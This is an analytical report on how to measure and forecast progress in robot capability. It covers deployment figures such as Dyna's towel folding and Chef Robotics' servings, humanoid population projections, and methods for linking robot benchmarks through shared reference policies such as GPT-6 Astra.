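Repeating the survey every year would give a rough trend. If the stages are numbered 1 to 5, the 14 tasks average 2.8. Moving three tasks up one stage each would raise the average to 3.0, but this could happen just because the raters judged those tasks slightly more generously. The stages also aren't equal steps, and a robot's success rate with jeans could rise from 75% to 95% without changing the laundry rating. A repeat survey could therefore show which kinds of task are advancing, but not much about how fast. To keep the standard constant, the raters could also rescore the 2026 evidence without looking at the old ratings.

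### Ratings that later events have changed

Laundry has now arguably reached the pilot stage. Gobano's towel-folding robot has worked a full shift in an industrial laundry, and home robots that fold clothes are on sale. PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) reports that Weave Robotics began taking orders in July for Isaac 1, at $7,999 or $449 a month. Isaac 1 is meant to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms. Its rival Neo, from 1X, costs $20,000.

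Epoch AI estimated that a home robot with more than 90% reliability at laundry and cleaning would open a large market even at about $20,000. Prices are already below that, but published reliability has not reached that threshold. Figure's robot succeeded at 56% of its chores in 30 unfamiliar homes. That test still strengthens the rating for tidying, because the survey had found no sign that Figure's robot could tidy in new places.

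Food delivery has moved towards production. Analysts expected revenue at Serve, which runs delivery robots on pavements, to rise from $2.7 million in 2025 to $26 million in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Serve also bought a maker of hospital robots in January, so some of the increase may come from outside food delivery. Revenue also doesn't show whether each delivery makes a profit.

The production rating for picking seems well supported. It is based partly on Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads boxes from trailers and containers. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) reports that the fleet now unloads about 800,000 boxes a week.

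### Dyna's napkins

Of the developers of laundry robots, Epoch AI thinks Dyna Robotics, a Californian startup, has the strongest evidence of sustained work. In April 2025 Dyna announced that its policy DYNA-1 had folded napkins for 24 hours without human help. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) describes how a pair of fixed arms took each napkin from a stack, folded it four times and put it in a bin. The success rate was 99.4%, and the robot worked at 60% of human speed.

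Reports differ on the number of napkins. SiliconANGLE (2025), which describes the run as an internal test, and Robotics & Automation News (2025) both give more than 700. Dyna's press release, RoboticsTomorrow's *Dyna Robotics Unveils DYNA-1* (2025), gives more than 800, and Pierce gives more than 850. The difference hardly affects the reliability estimate. With 850 napkins, a 99.4% success rate means about five failures, and the 95% Wilson interval is 98.6% to 99.7%.

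The day without help is weaker evidence than it sounds. A robot that needs help at random times, on average every eight hours, has a 5% chance of getting through 24 hours alone, so a single run can't rule out that the robot needs help about twice in a 16-hour day. If Dyna made several attempts and announced the best one, the robot could need help even more often.

### Two hundred thousand towels

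In a post on 8 January 2026, Dyna Robotics reported an output of over 200,000 towels from ten customers in the three months since deployment. The customers were all clients of one laundromat, Monster Laundry in Sacramento, so the figure covers a single site. Epoch AI adds that 99% of the towels met the quality standard.

The laundromat's owners, Craig and Michelle Taylor, gave their own account in Laundromat Resource's *The Robots are HERE! with Craig and Michelle Taylor*, a podcast apparently recorded around October 2025. After about two months, the robot was folding simple towels for seven commercial clients, from about 7 a.m. to 4 p.m. A Dyna trainer worked beside it and recorded demonstrations for new kinds of fold. Michelle Taylor estimated that about 90% of the seams lined up perfectly, a stricter standard than whether a client would accept the towel. The robot lost the most time when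 something went wrong, such as when it picked up two towels and had to detect the error and drop one.

These details allow a rough check of the 200,000, if a single robot did all the work every day:

| Working time | Towels per hour | Seconds per towel |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours a day for 3 months | 242 | 15 |
| 16 hours a day for 3 months | 136 | 26 |
| 9 hours a day for 5 months | 148 | 24 |

Heise online gives 16 hours as the longest working day for Dyna's robots at customers. The five months allow for the robot arriving in about August, as the Taylors' account implies. Even the slowest of these rates is nearly four times that of the napkin run. The count is possible because some towels need only one fold, but visitors kept telling the Taylors that they could fold faster than the robot. The figure would be easier to believe if there were a second robot. The laundromat streamed the robot's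 work live, so an outsider could have counted the towels for an hour, but nobody seems to have published a count.

The Taylors are not neutral witnesses, because they were partners in a pilot project and hoped the robot would attract customers and press coverage. They had calculated that it would break even at the fees Dyna suggested if it folded all their commercial laundry, but at two months it was handling only part of that laundry.

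For the laundry industry, 200,000 towels is a small number. One linen service in Queensland handled 700,000 towels and sheets a week, according to Trend (2022), which is 200,000 every two days. FANUC describes a purpose-built line in a German laundry that prepares up to 700 towels an hour for folding machines. A more flexible robot may be worth having in places too small for such a line, but the number of towels it handles then depends on how much those places wash.

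Folding uniform towels also doesn't test most laundry tasks, such as turning a shirt the right way out or sorting socks by owner. Dyna's chief executive told The Robot Report that in new environments the robot "simply works out of the box, with no additional data". That may be true of new places, since Dyna has shown the robot folding in a lobby and a parking lot, but at Monster Laundry the robot still needed demonstrations for new folds.

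Dyna has since found larger customers. *Napkin-Folding Robot Startup Dyna Robotics Eyes $3 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its robots folded nearly 1,600 napkins a day for the restaurant chain Din Tai Fung before a wider rollout began in August 2026, and that others fold towels for Best Western hotels. This is about twice the napkin output of the 2025 run, but we can't tell whether any robot became faster without knowing the number of robots, their hours and the type of fold. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) describes a newer Dyna robot that, according to the company, also loads washers, chops vegetables and stocks shelves. Success rates for those jobs would be better evidence of its range than a higher napkin count.

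### Robots in use and hours worked

The most common deployment figure is the number of robots installed or shipped. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts new industrial robots every year, and manufacturers announce their own shipments. Most of these machines repeat programmed movements, so the totals mainly measure investment in factories.

The number of robots deployed is a poor measure of their ability. Amazon has deployed more than a million, most of them with limited autonomy, as Epoch AI notes. Its Vulcan arm, which can pick up a book or a bag of sweets at close to human speed, counts the same as its Proteus robot, which carries loads around a warehouse floor. Buying another 100,000 robots like Proteus would raise the count by up to 10% without making any robot more capable, while new software that doubled the number of items Vulcan could handle would leave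 the count unchanged.

Purchases also depend on wages, interest rates, subsidies and the layout of the workplace. A robot that works 16 hours a day at 60% of human speed replaces 9.6 hours of human work. That saves $144 a day where labour costs $15 an hour and $288 where it costs $30, so the same robot could sell well in one country and badly in another. As for layout, Staples Canada removed the conveyors from its largest fulfilment centre to make room for robots.

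Paid hours show whether customers use the robots they have. RobotLAB's *Kura Sushi Integrates KettyBot to Elevate Service and Scale Smarter* reports that in the first quarter of 2026, 116 robots that bring drinks to restaurant tables averaged just over 4,000 working hours and about 21,000 tasks a month between them. That is 34 hours per robot per month, or little more than an hour a day. Together, the robots worked about as many hours as 25 full-time employees. These are a supplier's figures, and they depend on how busy the restaurants are. There is no comparable total for all robots.

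A robot can also work long hours while producing less than a person would in the same time. Gobano's robot worked at 68% of a person's rate, according to DeGeurin, so its 18-hour shift produced about as much as 12 hours of human work.

### Interventions and remote control

Interventions per hour come closer to measuring ability, because they show how often a robot can't continue alone. Companies rarely publish them, and there seems to be no regular industry figure for 2026. Dyna reported no interventions in one 24-hour run. Epoch AI says Amazon's Vulcan requests help in rare cases, but gives no number. Volunteers collect a similar measure, disengagements, for Tesla's driving system.

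A fall in the intervention rate can make a large economic difference. If each intervention takes three minutes and a robot needs one every ten minutes, one person can look after at most three robots. At one intervention an hour, the limit is 20. But managers can also cut interventions by giving the robot easier objects or having staff wait longer before stepping in. A useful series would keep the work and the rule for stepping in the same, and would also count finished items.

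Paid hours can be very misleading unless the company also reports what share of those hours was teleoperated, because a customer pays the same monthly fee whether a policy or a person controls the robot. People still teleoperate Neo for some chores. Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses, has said that many unusual situations required teleoperation. Neither report gives the percentage of work that was teleoperated.

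If the chores stayed the same and this share fell from 60% to 20%, that would be good evidence of better policies. But cheap remote labour can keep the share high even when the policy could manage alone. Customers who don't want strangers looking through a camera in their bedroom may also leave those chores undone, which would lower the share.

### Boxes, servings and cost

Counts of units handled are the easiest figures to find, because large numbers make good announcements. These counts are usually running totals, which rise even if nothing improves. At its present pace, the Stretch fleet would unload another 50 million boxes in about 14 months with no new robots and no improvement in grip.

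Chef Robotics, whose robots put food into trays on factory lines, has published enough milestones to calculate a rate. Chef Robotics' *100 Million Servings and Counting* (2026) announced the latest one in April 2026, and RoboticsTomorrow's *Physical AI Company Chef Robotics Completes 100 Million Servings in Production* gives the months of the earlier ones:

| Period | Rise in the total | Doubling time of the total | Servings per month |
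|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 – January 2024 | 1 to 10 million | 2.7 months | 1.0 million |
| January – August 2024 | 10 to 25 million | 5.3 months | 2.1 million |
| August 2024 – May 2025 | 25 to 50 million | 9 months | 2.8 million |
| May 2025 – April 2026 | 50 to 100 million | 11 months | 4.5 million |

The total took longer to double each time, although the robots were serving more food every month. The monthly rate is the better series, and it doubled about once a year. But Chef doesn't say how many robots were in use at each milestone, so we can't tell how much of the growth came from better robots rather than more robots.

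A Chef Robotics spokesperson defined a serving as one portion placed in a tray, according to Tech and Business' *Chef Robotics reaches 100 million servings milestone with AI-powered food automation*. A tray with chicken, rice and sauce can therefore count as three servings.

Chef also chose work that suited its robots. A fast-casual restaurant assembles meals for only about four hours a day, and one worker handles every ingredient. Factory lines run for 16 hours a day, and each worker handles one to four ingredients. The same robot could produce four times as many servings in the factory by working longer, and it would need fewer skills.

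Cost per unit combines speed, reliability and price, so it is the figure buyers care about most. Few companies publish it, but readers can sometimes calculate it from other numbers. According to a company announcement carried by Fortune (2026), AtomBite's M1, a robot that packs takeaway orders, costs restaurants with about 100 orders a day $2,200 to $2,900 a month. That works out at 73 to 97 cents per order. At 50 orders a day, the same robot would cost twice as much per order. A startup with money from investors can also charge less than its robots cost to run, so its price may fall because it raised more money. To separate ability from price, a forecaster would need robot hours and human minutes per unit as well as dollars.

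### From ten thousand humanoids to a billion

Some forecasts extend the number of robots itself. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, calculate when humanoid robots might become as numerous as people. They start from an estimated 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and a scenario with a billion in 2050. For the years between, they take the shape of a forecast for the United States by the bank Morgan Stanley and scale it up to the world. They then fit the equation

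da/dt = (q + r × a) × exp(K × a^γ)

where a is the number of humanoids in billions. The constant q stands for about 10,500 robots a year that factories add however few are in use. The term r × a adds growth in proportion to the existing stock, at 65% a year. K is negative, so the last factor slows growth as robots become common, and γ sets how early the slowing begins. At a billion robots, this factor has cut growth to 15% of what it would otherwise be.

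Continuing the fitted curve gives about 4 billion humanoids in 2100, compared with 10.2 billion people, so the number of humanoids would not reach the number of people this century. To reach it by 2050, the number of humanoids would have to grow by 73.5% every year for 25 years. The scenario already assumes average growth of 58%.

The curve passes close to all twelve points used for the fit, but this is a weak test because one point is a rough estimate for 2025 and the other eleven come from Morgan Stanley's forecasts. Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a scenario rather than a prediction. Using the US forecast for timing fixes the US share of the world's humanoids at about 6% throughout. If China adopts them first, the early world figures will be too low.

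The required average growth rate depends largely on the 2050 figure. Doubling the 2025 estimate to 20,000 would lower it only from 58% to 54% a year, while a 2050 stock of 100 million would lower it to 45%. On the curve to a billion robots, factories in 2050 would have to add about 98 million to the stock and, assuming robots last ten years, replace roughly another 100 million. Zaccone and colleagues point out that the world already has about 1.7 billion motor vehicles, so such numbers are possible, but that doesn't show people will want the robots.

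The equation implies about 34,000 humanoids in use in 2026 and 79,000 in 2027. A reliable census could check those numbers long before 2050, but none exists yet.

Even a correct count would not forecast ability. The fitted equation has no term for what a humanoid can do, and the definition of a humanoid excludes Stretch, Vulcan and Dyna's fixed arms, which do much of the paid handling work described above. Ability matters more in a separate part of the model, in which robots help to build other robots. If each robot lasts ten years, every robot would have to help build about 1.3 new ones over its life to reach parity by 2100. No data exist for estimating that contribution, so Zaccone and colleagues assume different values for it.

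### Paid use or tests?

The case for preferring paid use is strongest where reliability matters. Roboticists told Epoch AI that warehouse robots of this kind succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. By the formula used for Toyota's trials, distinguishing a 99% success rate from a 99.9% one takes about 1,050 trials of each robot, far more than most laboratories run. The Stretch fleet handles that many boxes in about 13 minutes. It also has to deal with dented boxes, badly packed trailers and the rush before Christmas, which a test designer might leave out. And a customer who keeps paying after a year probably finds the robot worth its price.

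But customers give robots the jobs they can already do. If a warehouse gives the awkward boxes to people, the robot's success rate covers only the easy ones. Robots can also sell well without broad ability. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are a $10 billion market, although each does one narrow job. And a new ability may exist for years before anyone sells it, because the robot is too expensive or isn't legally allowed on the pavement. A test can detect that ability early, include the hard cases and count the failures that a company would leave out of its announcement.

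Steady paid use is better evidence than a short test that a robot can do a particular job, but it is worse evidence of how quickly robots are becoming able to do other jobs, which is the subject of most forecasts. Companies could provide better evidence of progress with little extra work, since their robots already record most of what they do. If Dyna published towels folded per robot-hour and interventions per 1,000 towels every quarter, for the same clients and the same folds, forecasters could plot a trend for at least one task.

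## One language model on several robot tests and the search for a common scale

Researchers can't extend a trend in RoboDojo scores with a count of folded towels, because nobody knows how hard one is compared with the other. Researchers who track language models face the same problem whenever a benchmark saturates. They can partly solve it when many models have taken several of the same tests, because the overlapping results show how difficult each test is and let them put all the models on one scale. Few robot policies take enough of the same tests for this, but general-purpose language models might.

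### Joining two tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI publishes for each language model. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's ability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise with ability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts log-odds into a percentage. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

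Suppose three robot policies take an easy test and a hard one, both with a slope of 1:

| Policy | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A (2024) | 27% | – |
| B (2025) | 73% | 12% |
| C (2026) | – | 27% |

A's score on the easy test equals C's score on the hard one, so a chart of scores would show no progress. But B took both tests, and its log-odds were 1 on the easy test and −2 on the hard one, which makes the hard test 3 units harder. C's ability is therefore 3 units above A's, and C would score about 88% on the easy test. Without B, the scores of A and C could not be compared.

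However, one shared policy links the two tests only weakly. If each score comes from 50 trials, the standard error of the 3-unit gap is about 0.7. We also can't tell from B's results whether the two slopes are equal. If the hard test had a slope of 0.5, the same scores would put C 4 units above A. Comparing the slopes requires running at least two policies of different ability on both tests.

Ho and colleagues had far more overlap. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They then estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched all the scores. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. They set it at the difficulty of one old benchmark. The published index instead sets Claude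 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

On the paper's scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The points lie close to a straight line, even though the method does not use dates to estimate ability.

Its main simplification is to describe each model by one number. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Such differences can be much larger among robot policies, as they were between GPT-6 Astra and DM0.5 on RoboDojo.

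### π0.5 as a link

Robot tests rarely overlap in this way, because developers usually adapt a policy to one robot body and one set of tasks before they test it. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service built around this step, in which customers upload data, fine-tune a model and run the result on their own robots. For *Don't Throw Away the Tail* (2026), researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 424 demonstrations they had recorded on a YAM arm, then tested it on eight tasks, so the scores depend on both the model and the demonstrations.

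π0.5 still looks like the best candidate for a link among specialised policies, because it appears on so many leaderboards. Paxton notes in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* that older robot policies, π0.5 above all, stay near the top much longer than old language models do. But the name covers many different policies. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a simulated benchmark for flying robots that handle objects, π0.5 pressed a button in 0% of 30 trials without fine-tuning and in 100% after it. The older π0 managed 33% without fine-tuning and 93% after it, so even the order of the two depends on the preparation.

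RoboLab and RoboArena avoid most of this problem because π0.5, π0-FAST and π0 can run on both after training on DROID data, without recordings from either test. The three models rank in the same order on both. In log-odds, π0.5 leads π0 by 2.0 on RoboLab and by 0.78 in RoboArena's ratings, so one unit on RoboArena corresponds to about 2.6 units on RoboLab.

DreamZero's results can be used to check this conversion. It leads π0.5 by 0.59 on RoboArena, so the conversion predicts a lead of 1.5 units on RoboLab, or a success rate of about 64% compared with π0.5's 28%. But Paxton reports that π0.5 ranked above DreamZero on RoboLab as a whole and below it only on complex tasks. DreamZero's rating came from just 58 comparisons, so part of the error may be luck. DreamZero may also be better suited to the tasks that RoboArena's volunteers choose, in which case no single number would describe its ability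 on both tests.

Playground's index puts many policies on one scale, where each 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by ten. GPT-6.2 Astra leads π0 by about 800 points, which gives it odds of about 100 to 1. These odds measure which policy is likely to score higher, not whether it will complete a task, so a policy that reliably scored 21% wherever π0 scored 20% would also win nearly every comparison. Some ratings also rest on little evidence, such as GPT-6.2 Sol's, which came from a single robot benchmark.

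### GPT-6 Astra's results

A language model that controls a robot without fine-tuning can take almost any test whose organisers connect it to their robot. Within three months, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had a wide range of results:

| Test | Version | Robot | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent as Policy | GPT-6 | real YAM arms | whole task within 120 minutes | 64 of 70 |
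| RoboTwin | GPT-6 | simulated | success rate | 82.5% |
| RoboColiseum | GPT-6 | simulated | overall score | 76.0% |
| VLA-Arena | GPT-6 | simulated | success rate | 70.6% |
| Robocurve's six tasks | GPT-6 | real YAM arms | progress within 40 actions | 42.5% |
| RoboDojo | GPT-6 | simulated ARX arms | whole task within 100 turns | 22.5% |
| Ember-0 | GPT-6 | real YAM arms | success rate | 19.6% |
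| AA-Robotics-Sim | GPT-6.2 | simulated humanoid | progress, after practice | 71.0 points |
| Ember-0 | GPT-6.2 | real YAM arms | success rate | 41.2% |
| Robots' Last Exam | GPT-6.2 | free-floating grippers | whole job, one attempt | 1 of 16 |
| Robots' Last Exam | GPT-6.2 | simulated two-armed robot | whole job, one attempt | 0 of 16 |

The highest result comes from *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In their system, the model requests camera images, writes and runs its own programs, checks what the arm did and tries again. People judged the results. In this experiment, which Leet and colleagues cite, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight task configurations. Those seven included assembling parts, building block towers, turning dice and throwing an object at a target. The exception was folding both ends of a towel at once,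 which worked in three of five trials. Each configuration had only five or ten trials, so even eight successes in ten leave a 95% interval of 49% to 94%. But Jia and colleagues used harder tasks because they had found ordinary pick-and-place tasks too simple to be useful.

AA-Robotics-Sim tests how well language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid on ten household and light industrial tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced it in November. A month earlier, the company had released a first preview, AA-Robotics, in which models controlled physical robot arms in its laboratory. In the simulated test, a model practises each task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes.

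GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 attempts. The other 39 earned partial credit, averaging about 26 points out of 100, which brought its overall score to 71.0. It completed every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. No model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

Robots' Last Exam tests models on whole jobs, such as making milk tea or coffee, in simulated workplaces. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that all nine models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, scored zero with the Astribot S1, a mobile two-armed robot. Each model attempted each of 16 jobs once and finished none, and partly finished jobs received no credit. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for a model's success rate extends up to 19%.

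The same models tried the same jobs with two free-floating grippers, without arms or a base. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. The limits of the S1's joints and base therefore partly explain why the models finished no jobs with that robot. A reference program that could read the simulator's internal state had already completed every job, so the jobs are possible in the simulator, though perhaps not with the S1's arms.

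### Why the scores differ so much

Comparisons that change one thing at a time give a rough idea of how much each difference between tests matters:

| What changed | Model or system and test | Scores | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 Astra, Ember-0 | 19.6% to 41.2% | 1.1 |
| Interface | Claude Mythos Preview, ten LIBERO tasks | 6% to 32% | 2.0 |
| Time allowed | RoboDawn, RoboDojo trials, 60 to 240 commands | 31.2% to 47.2% | 0.7 |
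| Partial credit | GPT-6.2 Astra, AA-Robotics-Sim | 61% to 71% | 0.4 |
| Whole jobs or single steps | Claude Opus 5.5, Robots' Last Exam | 12.5% to 48.8% | 1.9 |

The difference in model versions can't explain the zero, because the newer version got it. But version matters when forecasters compare tests from September and November. On Ember-0, two and a half months of model development changed the score by about as much as a moderately harder set of tasks would.

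The interface can matter more. The LIBERO figures come from Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics*, in which Berman and colleagues let language models control several robots in different ways. When models moved a simulated arm directly, they completed 0% to 5.5% of the full set of LIBERO tasks. On ten of these tasks, Mythos Preview improved from 6% to 32% with the same arm once it could move a small cursor over the camera image and read off the object and distance at that point.

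Jia and colleagues found an even larger effect with GPT-6 Astra on a real arm. It built a block pyramid in all ten trials when it stayed in control throughout. When they used it in two earlier systems that prepare a program in advance and then run it unchanged, it succeeded in none of ten trials with one and one of ten with the other. In another study, though, programs that Opus 5.5 wrote in advance succeeded in 92% of trials. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of trials on the harder of two object-selection tests when it moved the arm directly, but in only 25% on the easier one when it chose from preset motions.

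Small details of the interface also affect results. On RoboColiseum, according to 新智元, removing the report of how far the arm had missed its target cut success at following instructions from 90% to 80% and raised the average time from 32.5 to 58 minutes.

The same model can score very differently depending on which tasks a benchmark includes. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), the model succeeded in 92% of trials at following routes and 82% at finding objects, but struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand. A benchmark made up mostly of navigation would therefore make it look far more capable than one made up mostly of finger work.

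Scores may not be comparable even when two tests use the same robot body. In July, no language model that Berman and colleagues tested could get a simulated G1 humanoid up from the floor. In November, every model in AA-Robotics-Sim walked the G1 to its goal in every navigation attempt. Standing up from a collapsed position and walking to a goal are different tasks, and each team connected the models to the robot in its own way, so the two results don't show how much the models improved in those four months.

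Time limits also differ widely. Jia and colleagues allowed two hours, and successful trials averaged 11 to 51 minutes, depending on the task. Leet and colleagues stopped every trial after 40 actions. On Robots' Last Exam, Fable 5.2 worked for about five hours per job on average. A faster interface can also be mistaken for a faster model. Jia and colleagues cut the average time for an assembly task from 37 minutes to under 8 by letting GPT-6 Astra send several actions at once and reuse its measurements.

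Scoring whole jobs makes a test much harder because errors accumulate. Robots' Last Exam also tests 80 steps separately, each from a correctly prepared starting point, and Opus 5.5 completed 48.8% of them. If each of the 16 jobs has five steps, and success at each step is independent, a model with this success rate would finish about 3% of jobs. Opus 5.5 did better, finishing two of the 16 (12.5%). The steps in a real job aren't independent, though, because badly pressed coffee grounds from one step can spoil the next.

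### What unlinked tests cost a forecast

Suppose robots improve by 1 log-odds unit a year, so that their success rate on an unchanging test would rise from 27% to 50% to 73%. Three laboratories report one score each, a year apart, each on a different, unrelated test. Test difficulty has a standard deviation of 1 unit, and each laboratory runs enough trials that chance error hardly matters.

A straight line through three evenly spaced scores has the slope

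yearly gain = (third score − first score) / 2

with the scores in log-odds. The middle score has no effect on the slope. The difficulty of the first and third tests adds an error of √(1² + 1²)/2, or about 0.71. The measured gain therefore falls within 1 ± 1.96 × 0.71, or between about −0.4 and 2.4 units a year, 95% of the time.

This range is too wide for most forecasts. Going from 50% to 95% success is a gain of about 3 units. At the true rate, robots would need three years. At 2.4 units a year they would need 15 months, and at −0.4 they would get worse.

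The assumed variation of 1 unit may also be too small. GPT-6 Astra's five success rates in the table, from 19.6% on Ember-0 to 91% for Agent as Policy, have a standard deviation of 1.7 units. The model was the same each time, so nearly all of this variation comes from the tests and interfaces. Five tests give only a rough estimate, but using 1.7 units widens the interval for the yearly gain to between −1.4 and 3.4.

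More data would help if the differences in difficulty were random. Five yearly scores instead of three would narrow the original interval to between 0.4 and 1.6. But designers tend to make new tests harder as systems improve, and Ho and colleagues found that language-model benchmarks have become harder over time. If each year's robot test were 1 unit harder than the last, the scores would stay level on average, and more years of data would make forecasters more confident in a wrong estimate.

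Linking the tests is faster than waiting. If each laboratory also runs the previous year's policy on its new test, and every score comes from 50 trials, each score has an error of about 0.3 units. Two comparisons between successive policies cover the two years, so the total gain has an error of about 0.6 and the yearly gain about 0.3. The interval is again 0.4 to 1.6, after only three years and 100 additional trials, and this time harder tests don't bias the result. This method assumes that the gap between two policies is about the same on both tests, which the DreamZero example puts in doubt.

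### Keeping one model as a reference

A language model could serve as the shared policy because laboratories with different robots could all run it without recording demonstrations. In the faster version of Jia and colleagues' system, successful trials took about 9 minutes and cost about $4 on average. Fifty such trials would take about 7.5 hours and cost about $200. Resets and failed attempts would add more time.

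As in Robocurve's test, the interface would have to stay the same. OpenAI can also withdraw GPT-6 Astra, and its successors may have different strengths. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding scores and robot ratings, but GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding scores predict. Playground believes that developers have started to train their models specifically for robots, although its data can't confirm this. If they also train for particular robot benchmarks, new models will be less useful for linking those benchmarks to others.

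Models with public weights are safer references, as they are on RoboArena. Jia and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and three versions of the open Qwen models through the same system on two simulated benchmarks, which is enough for a small joined scale:

| Model | VLA-Arena | RoboTwin | RoboTwin's lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.6% | 82.5% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.6, further trained | 57.5% | 62.3% | 0.2 |
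| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 33.7% | 48.0% | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.6, original | 0.8% | 8.3% | 2.4 |

Results from the first three models are fairly consistent, with RoboTwin easier by about half a unit. A model that scored 50% on VLA-Arena should therefore score about 62% on RoboTwin. The original Qwen3.6 gives a much larger difference, perhaps because the slopes differ or because 0.8% represents only a few successes. So a scale that lasts for years would need several reference models, just as RoboArena would need a series of reference policies.

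No reference model can yet link the two-armed version of Robots' Last Exam to other tests, because nine scores of zero give only a lower limit on its difficulty. That version will produce its first score useful for a trend when a model finishes a job.
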